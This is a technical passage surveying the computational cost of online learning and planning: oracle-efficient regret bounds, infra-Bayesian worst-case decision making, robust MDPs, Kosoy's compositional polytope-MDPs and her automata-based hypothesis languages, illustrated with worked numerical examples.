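Hazan and Koren asked how much an oracle helps when the experts have no known structure. Their algorithm brings the average regret below ε in total time of order √N/ε², up to logarithmic factors, compared with N/ε² for Hedge. It ranks the experts by the last round in which each leads. A random sample of somewhat more than √N experts almost certainly includes one of the top √N. The algorithm competes with that expert until the expert leads for the last time. From then on, at most √N different experts lead, so the algorithm only has to track those.

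Hazan and Koren also prove that no algorithm can do much better, since getting the average regret below 1/16 takes time of order at least √N/log³N. The proof uses a search problem in which each of N corners of a high-dimensional cube has a height, and only one corner is higher than all its neighbours. Finding out whether the greatest height is even or odd takes about √N queries. They turn this problem into a two-player game in which the oracle, given any set of corners, returns the highest corner among the set and its neighbours. The oracle helps a player climb only one step at a time, yet two players with low regret would soon solve the search problem.

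For N = 2¹⁰⁰ experts, √N is about 10¹⁵ steps, which take 13 days at a billion steps a second. For the 2¹⁰²⁴ rules that predict dust readings, √N is about 10¹⁵⁴ steps. An oracle halves the exponent, but a doubly exponential class is still infeasible.

The bound assumes an adversary and a learner that can learn about the experts only through the oracle and individual losses. Weakening the adversary can help. *Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning* (2026) cites efficient oracle-based algorithms for "smoothed" adversaries, which must draw each input from a distribution that is not too concentrated.

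When some hypothesis is exactly right and the learner knows all T inputs in advance but not their labels, the halving algorithm makes at most log₂ N mistakes. It predicts whatever most of the remaining hypotheses predict, so every mistake eliminates at least half of them. Even with these advantages, *The Complexity of Oracle-Efficient Realizable Transductive Learning* (Wu, 2026) proves that learners limited to polynomially many oracle calls must, in the worst case, make on the order of √(T log N) mistakes when log N is T raised to a fixed power between 0 and 1. This is no better than the known guarantee for labels that fit no hypothesis. With T = 10,000 and log₂ N = 100, halving makes at most 100 mistakes, while √(T log₂ N) is 1,000.

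Wu's hard classes put two prediction problems in sequence. Every hypothesis that contains the solution to the later problem begins with the correct labels for the earlier one, so seeing any of these hypotheses would reveal those labels. Wu adds decoy hypotheses that almost always fit a query at least as well, which keeps the oracle from returning the informative ones too soon. The learner then has to make nearly all the mistakes of both problems, and repeating the construction adds more mistakes.

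Halving avoids these mistakes because it counts how many hypotheses support each prediction, whereas an oracle returns only one hypothesis at a time. Context tree weighting does the equivalent of counting by using the structure of its hypothesis class. The learners in both lower bounds have no access to such structure.

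## Learners that guard against the worst case over a set of models

An infra-Bayesian learner averages over hypotheses as a Bayesian does, but each of its hypotheses is a set of distributions, so it must also find the worst member of each set and choose actions that guard against it. This extra work takes little computation when there are few outcomes, but it becomes hard when one unknown quantity affects many states at once or when a short description covers a very large number of outcomes.

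### The cost of a single decision

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) introduces the worst-case decision rule with the Ellsberg paradox. An urn holds red and black balls in unknown proportions, and a bet pays $100 if the next ball drawn is red. People usually value this bet below the same bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls, and they do the same when the bet is on black. No single probability of red explains both preferences, but a set of probabilities can. If the agent assumes only that the probability of red is between 0.3 and 0.7, a bet on either colour has a worst-case expected value of $30.

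If the agent picks the colour by tossing a fair coin, it wins half the time whatever the urn contains, so its worst case rises to $50. A worst-case agent may therefore do strictly better by randomizing, which never helps a Bayesian.

With n possible outcomes, a set of distributions is a region in n-dimensional space. If the region is a polytope, meaning it has flat sides, a program can store it as a list of k corners, called vertices, or m linear inequalities. Expected reward is linear in the probabilities, so at least one vertex always gives the lowest expected reward in the set. For an agent with A actions, the steps of a decision take the following amounts of computation.

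| Step | k vertices | m inequalities |
|---|---|---|
| Store the set | kn numbers | About mn numbers |
| Update on an observation | One Bayesian update per vertex | Almost nothing if the agent keeps all the old unknowns; eliminating them can make the list exponentially longer |
| Find the worst member for one action | k expected values | A linear program with n unknowns |
| Find the best randomized action | A linear program with A + 1 unknowns | A linear program with about A + m unknowns |

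Every step can run in time polynomial in the length of the list of vertices or inequalities, but either list can be exponentially longer than the other. For example, 100 upper limits and the usual rules for probabilities are enough to describe the set of all distributions over 100 outcomes in which no outcome has a probability above 0.02. Each vertex of this set gives 0.02 to fifty outcomes and zero to the rest, so there are about 10²⁹ vertices. The worst member is still easy to find, because it gives 0.02 to each of the fifty outcomes with the lowest rewards. Conversely, a region with 200 vertices can need 2¹⁰⁰ inequalities.

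The agent also has to add up the weighted worst cases of all the sets in its prior. Keeping the sets separate adds only one unknown per set to the linear program, whereas merging twenty sets with two vertices each can produce a set with about a million vertices. A mixture of N separate sets with k vertices each then takes about as much computation as a Bayesian mixture of kN distributions, which is still infeasible when N is 2¹⁰⁰.

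### Updating without reversing a plan

An agent can abandon its own plan if it updates its set by conditioning each distribution on what it has seen, which seems like the natural method. Suppose the robot can act only if a lamp by the door lights up, and otherwise earns nothing. Once the lamp is lit, staying earns 1. Going through the door earns 2 if there is a room behind it and 0 if there are stairs. The robot's set has two vertices, P and Q.

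| | Probability that the lamp lights | Probability of a room once it is lit | Value of planning to go | Value of planning to stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Q | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

Before the lamp lights, going is the better plan because its worst case is 0.36, compared with 0.20 for staying. When the lamp lights, the robot conditions P and Q separately. Going is now worth 0.8 under P and 1.8 under Q, while staying is worth 1 under both. Staying now has the better worst case, so the robot drops its plan, even though the plan already allowed for the lamp lighting.

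The infra-Bayesian update is dynamically consistent, which means it rules out such reversals. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes it as equivalent to an earlier rule by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler. For each vertex, the agent also remembers the probability that vertex assigned to the observations so far, and the reward the agent's plan would have earned in the futures those observations ruled out. Here the second quantity is zero, and the first restores the comparison of 0.36 with 0.20, so the robot goes.

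This bookkeeping takes little compute when the list of vertices is short. But the second quantity depends on what the agent would have done in situations that never arose, so computing it requires the agent's plan for those situations too.

The list is short only if the same member of the set applies at every step. If the environment can instead switch between two distributions after every history, and each step has two possible observations, then the first five steps involve 31 histories with two options each. That gives 2³¹, or about two billion, combinations. No agent could keep listing them as the number of steps grows, but in some environments it can plan without the list.

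### Robust MDPs

In a robust MDP, each state and action has a set C(s,a) of possible transition distributions. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, treat it as a zero-sum game in which the agent chooses an action and an opponent, called nature, chooses the distribution from the set. Value iteration needs only one extra minimum:

$$V_k(s)=\max_a\ \min_{P\in C(s,a)}\Big(r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s')\,V_{k-1}(s')\Big)$$

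Suppose each attempt to cross between rooms in the robot's flat succeeds with a probability between 0.25 and 0.5 that may change between attempts. With two steps left, crossing from the left room is worth 1.25 in the worst case, and staying is worth 2. With five steps left, both are worth 5, and with six or more, crossing is better. A robot that knows the probability is 0.5 already prefers crossing with four steps left.

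Computing the minimum adds k sums, or one linear program, for each state and action at each step, so planning still takes time polynomial in the number of states. This works because the worst case can be chosen separately at each state and action, a condition called rectangularity.

Finding the worst case separately for each situation can give the wrong answer when the situations share an unknown. Suppose a fair coin toss sends a robot to one of two wooden doors, and the robot earns 1 if it gets through. The first door sticks in damp air and the second in dry air. If the dampness at both doors is x, between 0 and 1, the robot gets through the first door with probability 1 − x and the second with probability x. Its overall chance is one half whatever x is. If the dampness could differ between the doors, the worst case would be damp air at the first and dry air at the second, and the robot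 would earn 0.

Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem proved in 2013 that planning is NP-hard when nature's choices can be linked in arbitrary ways. Extending the example to a formula with n variables and m clauses shows why:

1. Nature fixes a number x_j between 0 and 1 for each variable, once and for all.
2. Chance picks one of the clauses, and the robot walks through one room for each literal in it.
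3. The robot gets through a room for "x_j" with probability 1 − x_j, and through a room for "not x_j" with probability x_j. It earns 1 if it gets through all the rooms.

If every x_j is 0 or 1, the robot earns its reward exactly when the chosen clause is false. Values in between can't make the worst case any worse, because the expected reward is linear in each x_j separately (as long as no clause mentions a variable twice). The worst case is therefore an assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible. The worst-case expected reward is 0 if some assignment satisfies them all, and at least 1/m otherwise.

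The robot makes no decisions here, so even evaluating a policy is NP-hard. If the robot can instead take a sure reward of 1/(2m), choosing the better option is also NP-hard. With three literals per clause, Håstad's theorem implies that even estimating the worst-case reward to within 0.06 is NP-hard. These problems are hard even though the environment has only about 3m states and 2n inequalities describe nature's options.

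An agent can always plan as if nature chose separately in every room. This makes planning easy, and the guarantee is still valid because nature has only gained options. But the guarantee may be useless, as in the formula example, where it is 0 for every formula because nature can block a room on every route. Wiesemann and colleagues also identified a useful intermediate case, in which nature's choices may be linked across actions in the same state but not across states. Planning still takes polynomial time in this case, though the best policy may have to randomize.

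Infra-Bayesian agents face both situations. In the setting of Appel and Kosoy, each hypothesis about an MDP is rectangular because nature may choose again at every step, but a prior over several hypotheses is not rectangular because the same hypothesis remains true throughout. If every set contains a single distribution, the agent is an ordinary Bayesian, so the NP-hardness of Bayesian planning with traps also applies to infra-Bayesian agents.

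### Learning which sets are right

An infra-Bayesian learner's regret is how far its reward falls short of what it could have guaranteed if it had known the true hypothesis. Kosoy studies this regret for bandits in which each action has an unknown set of outcome distributions.

One of her examples is a city that sets the timing of its traffic lights every day. One road leads from a residential area to the beach, another leads to the cinema, and a third crosses both. The expected total number of leisure trips is an unknown constant, but the split between beach and cinema may change from day to day, and drivers may react abruptly to small changes in the lights. The usual stochastic bandit model fails because the split has no fixed distribution, and the usual adversarial model fails because there are infinitely many timings and the reward need not vary smoothly between them. A set of distributions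 can describe this situation because it can fix the expected total without specifying the split.

Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, works as follows:

1. Among the hypotheses not yet excluded, pick the one with the highest guaranteed reward.
2. Play its best arm repeatedly, until the average outcome can narrow the range of remaining hypotheses substantially in some direction.
3. Exclude the hypotheses that do not fit the average outcome, and go back to 1.

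If the average outcome is close to what the chosen hypothesis allows, the agent has earned about as much as it was promised. If it isn't, the agent can soon exclude the hypothesis. Over T rounds, the regret is, up to logarithmic factors and a term that does not grow with T, at most of order

$$\frac{R}{S}\,D_Z^{\,2}\,D_W^{\,5/6}\,\sqrt T$$

D_Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, and D_W is the number of linear conditions that a hypothesis places on the average outcome. R reflects how unevenly the description scales different hypotheses and arms. S is the sine of the smallest angle at which the sets meet the boundary of the space of outcomes, so the bound gets worse as that angle shrinks.

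If different hypotheses are separated by a margin g, the regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, T, but the constants can be very large. For a repeated game in which each player has three moves, the bound is of order 9^(17/3)·(ln T)/g, and 9^(17/3) is about 255,000. An ordinary adversarial bandit algorithm has regret of order √(3T). With g = 0.1, and ignoring other constants and hidden logarithms, the logarithmic bound is smaller only after about 3 × 10¹⁵ rounds.

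The sets in this theorem come from equations, such as "the expected total is 0.6". Sets that come from inequalities can be much harder to learn. In one of Kosoy's lower bounds, the set of possible outcomes approaches a ball in D dimensions, an arm is a direction, and the reward is how far the outcome lies in that direction. In the limit, each hypothesis requires only that the average outcome lie on one side of some plane. An arm can then always get the worst possible outcome unless it points within 60 degrees of the one safe direction. In a hundred dimensions, fewer than one direction in a million is that close. The regret is at least of order T^((D−3)/(D−1)), which is T^0.98 for D = 101.

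These theorems bound only how much data the learner needs. Kosoy writes that her analysis "ignored computational complexity", and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists how much computation learning takes in this setting as an open problem. Even picking the most promising hypothesis requires a joint search over hypotheses, arms and nature's responses.

Appel and Kosoy extend the theory to any class of set-valued models, including robust MDPs. Their method combines a decision rule with a forecaster, which is a prediction market with one bettor per hypothesis. The bettor for a true hypothesis reliably gains wealth when the market's forecast strays from what that hypothesis allows. Another bettor gains when the market overestimates rewards. The market sets its odds so that total wealth stays constant, which means no bettor can profit forever. The forecasts must therefore come close to what the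 true hypothesis allows and cannot remain too optimistic.

Given the forecast, the agent chooses probabilities for its actions that minimize the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient. Roughly, this is the reward the agent might still lose under hypotheses that its data would hardly distinguish from the forecast. If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of the allowed difference, and the forecaster's errors grow more slowly than T, the regret is of order T^p for some p below 1. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power, no algorithm achieves such a regret bound.

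For a finite class of N hypotheses, the forecaster's total squared error is at most ln(2N/δ) with probability 1 − δ. With 2¹⁰⁰ hypotheses and δ = 0.01, the bound is only about 75, but running the market requires updating 2¹⁰⁰ bettors, the same computational obstacle as in Bayesian averaging.

For linear bandits of Kosoy's kind, the new bound grows with D_Z instead of its square. For robust MDPs with S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps, with rewards scaled so that an episode is worth at most about 1, the regret is of order

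$$H\sqrt{S^3AT}$$

up to logarithmic factors. An earlier bound by Tian and colleagues grows as T^(2/3). For two states, two actions and 100 steps, and without constants and logarithms, the new bound brings the average regret per episode down to 0.1 after 16 million episodes. The older one, rescaled to the same rewards, needs 4 billion.

Appel and Kosoy state that their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm achieves regret of order √T with a polynomial dependence on H, S and A. They cite an algorithm that achieves this if the agent can observe nature's choices, as a chess player sees the opponent's moves. They consider this assumption unnatural when nature stands for whatever a model leaves out. For example, a robot can see where it ended up but not the probabilities nature chose.

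*Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025) studies a simpler setting that involves prediction but no rewards or actions. The learner may predict several labels at once, and its prediction is correct if it includes the true label and no label that the true hypothesis rules out. Kosoy described the work as a preliminary step towards frugal compositional languages, her candidates for building the hypotheses of a frugal universal prior.

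Suppose the robot must predict each day whether a given room of a large building will be clean or dirty. Every room can be either, except for one unknown room that is always clean. Saying "clean or dirty" about that room is a mistake, but the robot gets no sign of it. Saying "clean" about any other room is a mistake whenever the room turns out dirty. A reasonable strategy is to say "clean or dirty" until a room has been clean on k visits and never dirty, and then to say "clean" until it is found dirty. The special room causes at most k mistakes. Each other room causes at most one, and in N days at most N/k rooms reach k visits. With k = √N, the robot makes at most 2√N mistakes, or 200 in 10,000 days.

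No strategy does much better here. An opponent can show the robot one room after another, up to √N times each, keeping the room clean unless the robot says "clean", in which case the opponent makes it dirty that day. If the robot never says "clean" for some room, that room can be the special one, and the robot has already made √N mistakes. *Ambiguous Online Learning* proves that for every hypothesis class, the number of mistakes either stays bounded, grows as √N up to logarithmic factors, or grows in proportion to N. A quantity called the ambiguous Littlestone dimension gives the exact number in the bounded case. These theorems are about the number of mistakes, and a learner that makes few mistakes may still be slow to run.

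### Whether coarse hypotheses save computation

A set of models can leave out details that a single full model has to specify. Appel and Kosoy suggest that such sets may be much easier to specify and learn in rich environments. They can also make planning much easier. Suppose there are a hundred lamps and the robot's reward depends only on lamp 1. Under one hypothesis, pressing a switch turns lamp 1 on with probability at least 0.9, and the other lamps are unconstrained. The robot can plan with two states instead of 2¹⁰⁰, and its guarantee of 0.9 holds however the other lamps behave.

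Leaving things out of a hypothesis is not enough to make the worst case easy to compute. Take a formula about lamps 1 to 99, and suppose that under a hypothesis, the only constraint is that, for each clause of the formula, either the clause is true or lamp 100 is on. The robot's reward is 1 if lamp 100 is on and 0 otherwise. If some pattern of the first 99 lamps makes every clause true, lamp 100 can be off, and the worst case is 0. Otherwise, lamp 100 must be on, and the worst case is 1. With n lamps in place of a hundred, even a rough estimate of the worst case is therefore NP-hard, although the robot has nothing to decide and the hypothesis is very coarse. The hypothesis has few inequalities, but they constrain 2ⁿ outcomes, so the linear program that looked easy to solve for a small set has 2ⁿ unknowns.

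The best evidence for the hope comes from a step in Appel and Kosoy's proof. They replace each robust MDP with a much coarser one. For every state and time step, the coarse model names one recommended action, a number f(s') for each possible next state s', and a threshold c. It claims only that, after the recommended action,

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,\text{reward}+f(s')\,]\ \ge\ c$$

and says nothing about what any other action does. Every robust MDP in their class has a coarse substitute of this form. The substitute is true whenever the original is, and low regret against it implies low regret against the original.

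If f gives the guaranteed future reward from each next state, then c is the guaranteed reward from the current state, and the agent only has to follow the recommendations. Planning for such a hypothesis takes almost no computation because the hypothesis already contains the plan. In Appel and Kosoy's construction, coarseness moves the computation from planning to learning, because the learner must find the right hypothesis among all combinations of recommendations and thresholds. They have no efficient algorithm for this search.

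A coarse hypothesis can also be easy to plan with because it guarantees very little. If the robot at the door allows every probability of a room from 0 to 1, it can decide at once to stay, and it will stay even if there is almost certainly a room. A useful hypothesis has to constrain the things that rewards depend on, in a form that makes the worst case easy to compute. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes that an agent might learn such a coarse version of its prior, plan with it, and look for a counterexample whenever the plan earns less reward than the coarse version guarantees. This assumes that a coarse version with feasible planning exists and that the agent can produce the counterexamples.

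## Building large environments from parts that can be planned for

Kosoy's compositional polytope-MDPs are a language for describing environments. An environment described this way may have exponentially many states, but an agent can still find the best policy in time polynomial in the length of the description. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists the language as one possible starting point for a frugal universal prior.

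The language uses two regularities of everyday life. Many processes run side by side without affecting each other. For example, someone can choose next month's exercise routine and next month's research goals more or less separately. Other processes run inside slower ones. Planning a trip to Paris includes booking a hotel, which involves navigating a website, which involves moving a finger to the right key. A person can do all this without planning the walk down the airport escalator.

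Littman and colleagues had called for a theory of such structure in 1995. Researchers already had techniques for splitting an MDP into loosely connected parts, but no clear mathematical account of when they quickly give good approximations.

### Behaviour as frequencies

The smallest building blocks, or atomic terms, are MDPs with an explicit list of states and no traps. The language summarizes each one by the long-run behaviour it allows. An agent that follows a fixed policy for a long time spends some fraction x(s,a) of its steps in state s taking action a. These fractions can't be negative, they add up to 1, and for every state s' they satisfy

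$$\sum_a x(s',a)=\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,P(s'\mid s,a)$$

The left side is how often the agent is in s', and the right side is how often it arrives there. All these conditions are linear, so the possible frequencies form a polytope.

For the robot's two-room flat, the polytope is a triangle. At one corner the robot always cleans the left room and earns an average of 1 per step. At another it always cleans the right room and earns 2, and at the third it tries to cross at every step and earns 0. Every other long-run behaviour is a mixture of these three.

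A linear program finds the best frequencies. Dividing x(s,a) by the total for state s then gives the probability of taking action a in that state. *Online Learning in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2017) explains that every corner of the polytope comes from a deterministic policy, so some deterministic policy is always optimal.

So that MDPs can be connected, Kosoy gives each state of an atomic term a polytope called its *input*. The agent acts by picking a point in this polytope, and the transition probabilities must be an affine function (a linear function plus a constant) of that point. When the agent has an ordinary list of actions, each point gives the probability of choosing each action.

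### Independent parts side by side

The product, one of the language's two operations, combines two environments into one. The combined state records the state of each part and which part is active. At each step, the active part's state changes according to that part's own rules, and then the other part may become active. Kosoy allows any switching rule that switches often enough. Whichever part is active, the reward is c₁r₁ + c₂r₂, where r₁ and r₂ are the parts' own rewards and c₁ and c₂ are nonnegative constants.

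Any long-run behaviour in one part is compatible with any long-run behaviour in the other, so the agent can plan for each part separately. Ten parts of five states each take 50 states to describe. Joining them takes nine products, each adding a two-way switch, so the combined MDP has 5¹⁰ × 2⁹ = 5 billion states. Value iteration would have to update all 5 billion values repeatedly. Planning by parts requires solving ten linear programs, each with 15 unknowns if there are three actions per state.

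The product also makes the hundred lamps easy to plan for if no lamp affects another and the reward is a weighted sum over lamps, which rules out a reward for having all hundred lamps on at once.

### Fast processes inside slow ones

The other operation, nesting, places a fast MDP inside each state of a slow one. The frequencies of the agent's behaviour at the fast level serve as its action at the slow level.

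Suppose the robot cleans its flat under a contract that the owner reviews about once every 1,000 steps. A premium contract adds 3 per step to the usual cleaning rewards, and a basic contract adds nothing. The owner only looks at the left room. After a review, the robot gets a premium contract with probability p, where p is the fraction of steps since the last review that it spent cleaning that room.

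The nested MDP has four states, one for each combination of contract and room. At each step, the room changes according to the flat's rules with probability 0.999, and a review happens with probability 0.001. In general, each slow state has its own fast MDP, and the nested MDP has as many states as all the fast MDPs combined.

Kosoy's definition requires an affine function from fast-level frequencies to slow-level actions, and the fast level must be able to produce every slow-level action. Here the function picks out the frequency p of cleaning the left room, which can take any value from 0 to 1. Planning starts at the fast level:

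1. For each p, find the best cleaning reward the robot can earn while spending a fraction p of its time cleaning the left room. It should clean the right room for the rest of the time, so it earns p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p per step.
2. Treat p as the action in a slow MDP with two states, basic and premium. The reward is 2 − p, plus 3 under a premium contract. A robot that always chooses the same p earns 2 − p + 3p = 2 + 2p on average. The best choice is p = 1 under both contracts, for an average of 4.
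3. Return to the fast level and find a policy with p = 1. The robot goes to the left room and stays there.

A robot that considered only the cleaning rewards would stay in the right room, earn 2 per step and never get a premium contract.

An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps to achieve something else. Cleaning the left room is an instrumental goal in this example. A premium contract yields 3,000 more than a basic one over 1,000 steps, and each step of cleaning the left room raises the probability of getting one by about 1/1,000, so each such step is worth 3 more than its immediate reward. If we add this 3 to the immediate reward, the flat becomes an ordinary MDP in which cleaning the left room gives a reward of 4 and cleaning the right room gives 2. The robot can then plan its cleaning without considering contracts. With more levels, each level assigns values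 in this way to outcomes at the level below. For example, the wish to book a hotel gives value to reaching the right web page, which gives value to pressing a particular key.

### What the conditions rule out

The agent can pass a fast level's rewards upward in this way only if the best reward for each slow-level action is an affine function of that action, as 2 − p is. To make this easy to check, Kosoy requires the description of each input polytope to list both its corners and its inequalities. For each corner, a linear program tests whether the fast level can produce that action with the reward the affine function gives. Further linear programs test whether the fast level can leave the polytope or earn more than the function gives. Points between corners need no separate check, because the agent can mix the behaviours that produce the corners.

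The list of corners can become too long to use, as it can for an infra-Bayesian agent's sets. If a slow state responded separately to forty fast processes, each summarized by a number between 0 and 1, its possible inputs would form a forty-dimensional cube with about 10¹² corners.

The reward condition excludes some easy problems. Suppose the flat also had a hall where cleaning earned 1.9 per step, and the owner counted a step spent there as half a step in the left room. The best cleaning reward would fall slowly from 2 to 1.9 as p rose to 0.5, then quickly to 1 at p = 1. The language excludes this example because the function bends at p = 0.5, although a linear program could still solve it. But larger fast levels can produce exponentially many bends, whereas an affine function needs only a constant and one coefficient per dimension.

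Slow transitions must also be affine in the frequencies. An owner who granted a premium contract whenever p was above 0.9 would violate this condition, and many exams, deadlines and safety limits would too.

Atomic terms have to be communicating because the possible frequencies would otherwise depend on where the process starts. A robot at the bottom of the staircase can only produce p = 0, whatever the slow level requires. Kosoy suggests that the language might not need this condition if it used only the reachable frequencies, but she has not worked this out.

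The timescales must also be far apart. With 1,000 steps between reviews, a robot that has to change rooms loses about two steps, or 0.2 per cent of its time. If reviews came every four steps on average, it would lose half its time and could not get close to p = 1. A description in this language therefore covers a range of MDPs, and the planned policy approaches the optimum as slow transitions become rarer. Kosoy gives no bound on the loss for any particular separation.

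This requirement also limits how many levels a hierarchy can have. If the fastest steps take a second and each level is a hundred times slower than the one below, a step at the fifth level takes about three years and a step at the sixth about three centuries. Five nested levels of five states each have only 3,125 combined states, so very large state spaces have to come mostly from products.

Products, however, allow no interaction. Objects that affect each other at the same speed must share an atomic MDP that lists all their joint states. Ten interacting objects with five states each would need nearly ten million states. The language avoids the hardness of Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's queueing networks by excluding most such interactions, so it is doubtful that these two operations alone could describe the real world.

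### Factored MDPs, options and open components

Factored MDPs allow interaction between parts of the state. *What type of inference is planning?* (2024) describes them with a graph with few connections, where each part of the next state depends directly on only a few parts of the current one. This keeps the description short, but planning can still be very hard. A row of n cells, each changing according to its own state and its two neighbours' states, can simulate a computer with n cells of memory. Deciding whether a particular cell ever turns on and produces a reward is therefore PSPACE-hard, even if the agent has no choices.

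Learning a factored MDP takes less data than its number of states suggests. Ian Osband and Benjamin Van Roy proved in 2014 that, if the agent knows which variables depend on which, its regret can be polynomial in the number of parameters in the short description. Their algorithms call a planner whose running time they do not count, so this learning guarantee does not come with efficient planning. Polytope-MDPs can be planned for efficiently but have no learning guarantee.

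Hierarchical reinforcement learning usually handles timescales with *options*. An option is an action that can last many steps, with its own policy and a rule for when to stop, as *A Translation of Probabilistic Event Calculus into Markov Decision Processes* (2025) explains. For example, the policy for the option "go to the right room" is to keep trying to cross, and the option ends on arrival. Planning with options takes fewer decisions, but the result depends on which options are available. *Compositional planning in Markov decision processes* (Liu and Fu, 2018) calls a policy built from given sub-policies "semi-optimal" because it is the best only among plans that use those sub-policies. Kosoy's fast-level polytope instead includes every long-run behaviour, so planning with it loses nothing in the limit of widely separated timescales.

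Options also make it harder to define the slow-level problem. *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses a two-level system in which the high level sets a goal every T steps. What happens next depends on the low-level policy, so the high-level MDP changes while the low level learns. In Kosoy's construction, the slow-level actions are frequencies, which have the same effect whichever fast-level policy produces them. Options of different lengths also complicate discounting. *Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning* (2026) discounts the future by a fixed factor per high-level decision, however long that decision takes to carry out, and describes this as an approximation that simplifies planning.

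*A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, 2026) studies how errors spread through a decision system built from open components. Each component takes a state and an action and returns a new state and a reward. Under a fixed policy, it turns estimates of future value into estimates of current value. Components can be connected in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop. Zhang proves that replacing a component with a similar one has a limited effect on the whole system's value, provided the feedback loops discount the future enough. For a single loop with discount factor γ, an error of at most ε per step changes the value by at most ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the change is at most 1.

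Polytope-MDPs have no comparable error bound for timescales that are only moderately far apart. But Zhang's results apply to evaluating a policy that is already known, so they don't show how hard it is to find a good one, and the paper offers no new learning algorithm.

### Learning the parts

Kosoy proves no regret bound for the proposal and gives no learning algorithm. An agent that doesn't know its environment would have to discover which parts are independent, which are nested, and how behaviour at one level affects the next. If each of the 5 billion states in the earlier example had an arbitrary label, the labels would not help the agent identify the ten small parts. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* therefore proposes adding the representation of states and actions to the language, and looking for regret bounds, first for algorithms with unlimited computing time and then for efficient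 ones.

The affine conditions may help with learning. The password game is hard because an almost correct password has no more effect than a completely wrong one. In a polytope-MDP, if a slow transition depends on forty independent fast processes, its probability is a sum of one contribution from each. An agent can therefore improve its behaviour in one process at a time and, given enough data, see the effect. This removes one obstacle to a regret bound based on description length, but nobody has shown that it is enough.

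Existing work on learning by parts assumes more prior knowledge. *Categorical Semantics of Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (Bakirtzis, Savvas and Topcu, 2022) gives sufficient conditions for learning the parts of a task separately to produce the same optimal policy as learning the whole. *Compositional Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Jong and Stone) combines optimistic exploration with MAXQ, an older method in which the designer supplies the task hierarchy.

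In a later review of her 2023 account, Kosoy mentioned an unpublished draft on compositional polytope-MDPs by her students in MATS, a mentoring programme for alignment researchers. She hoped they would complete it in 2025, but as of October 2026 no published version seems to be available. The posts she lists for the first half of 2025 announce papers on ambiguous online learning and on infra-Bayesian regret bounds, but none on polytope-MDPs.

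The work on ambiguous online learning was an attempt to learn a model one part at a time. Kosoy reported in 2025 that the ambiguous Littlestone dimension behaves well under some ways of splitting up a hypothesis class. But she had not made much progress in turning this into computationally efficient algorithms, and had become more optimistic about other approaches to compositional learning.

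## A language of composed automata for hypotheses

Polytope-MDPs describe environments that unfold in time. In 2023 Kosoy sketched a second compositional language, for hypotheses about what programs compute. A metacognitive agent, which can run programs and learn from their outputs, needs such hypotheses to predict a program's output before running it. The language is made of automata that write and run other automata.

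### Automata on strings, trees and graphs

A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time. It has finitely many states, and its current state and the next symbol determine the state it moves to. For example, an automaton with two states, "even" and "odd", can track the parity of the number of ones read so far. On 10110 it ends in "odd". A transducer is an automaton that also writes output. If the parity automaton writes 1 after each symbol that leaves it in "odd" and 0 otherwise, it turns 10110 into 11011.

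A tree automaton works upwards from the leaves of a tree and gives each node a state that depends on the states of the nodes below it. For example, the expression (3 + 4) × 5 is a tree with numbers at its leaves. An automaton with the states "odd" and "even" labels 3 odd, 4 even and 5 odd. Its rule for addition makes the sum odd, and its rule for multiplication then makes the product odd. This gives the parity of the result without computing 35, and the same rules work for every expression made from sums and products. A string automaton that read such expressions from left to right would have to keep track of the open brackets, and no finite number of states is enough to do that for arbitrarily deep nesting.

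Trees also have a weakness. Programs often define a value once and use it many times, but a tree repeats the definition at each use. Let x₁ be 3 + 4, and let each later x be the previous one multiplied by itself. Defining x₃₁ takes 31 short lines, but as a tree it contains 2³⁰, or about a billion, copies of 3 + 4. A graph contains each shared part only once.

Shared parts also affect probabilities. A probabilistic tree automaton treats two copies of a subroutine as independent. If it assigns a 50% chance to the subroutine's output being odd, it also assigns a 50% chance to one copy's output being odd and the other's even, although identical deterministic programs always give the same output. In Kosoy's probabilistic version, the automata draw random bits from a common source and reuse bits already drawn, so identical subroutines get matching results.

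### Wires and boxes

Kosoy's *string machines* are loop-free diagrams of boxes joined by wires. A wire carries either a state or a piece of data, such as a string, a tree or a program graph. Each box is a transducer that reads one primary input symbol by symbol. It can copy its other, auxiliary inputs into its output but cannot read them.

A box keeps pieces of unfinished output in variables as it reads its input. At each symbol, it changes state and rebuilds every variable from the old variables and some fixed pieces. It can therefore add symbols to the front of its output, whereas an ordinary transducer can only add them to the end. For example, a box with one variable can reverse its input by putting each new symbol at the front of that variable. As it reads 110, the variable becomes 1, then 11, then 011.

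One of Kosoy's examples shows how much shorter a composed description can be. The task is to check whether a string agrees with some sequence that repeats every n symbols. The string 1011011 passes for n = 3, because it repeats the block 101. The string machine is a chain of n boxes, numbered from 0 to n − 1:

1. Box k checks that the symbols at positions k, k + n, k + 2n and so on are all equal. It only has to track the current position modulo n and the symbol it expects at its own positions.
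2. If the check succeeds, the box passes the string on unchanged. If not, it passes on an error mark, which every later box repeats.
3. The string agrees with a periodic sequence if it comes out of the last box intact.

For strings of zeros and ones, each box needs 3n + 1 states. With n = 40, the forty boxes have 4,840 states in total. A single automaton for the same task needs at least 2⁴⁰ states, about a trillion, because after the first forty symbols it must be in a different state for every string it might have read. The composed description grows polynomially in n, while the flat table grows exponentially. Kosoy thinks any regular expression (a standard notation for string patterns) for the task would also be exponentially long.

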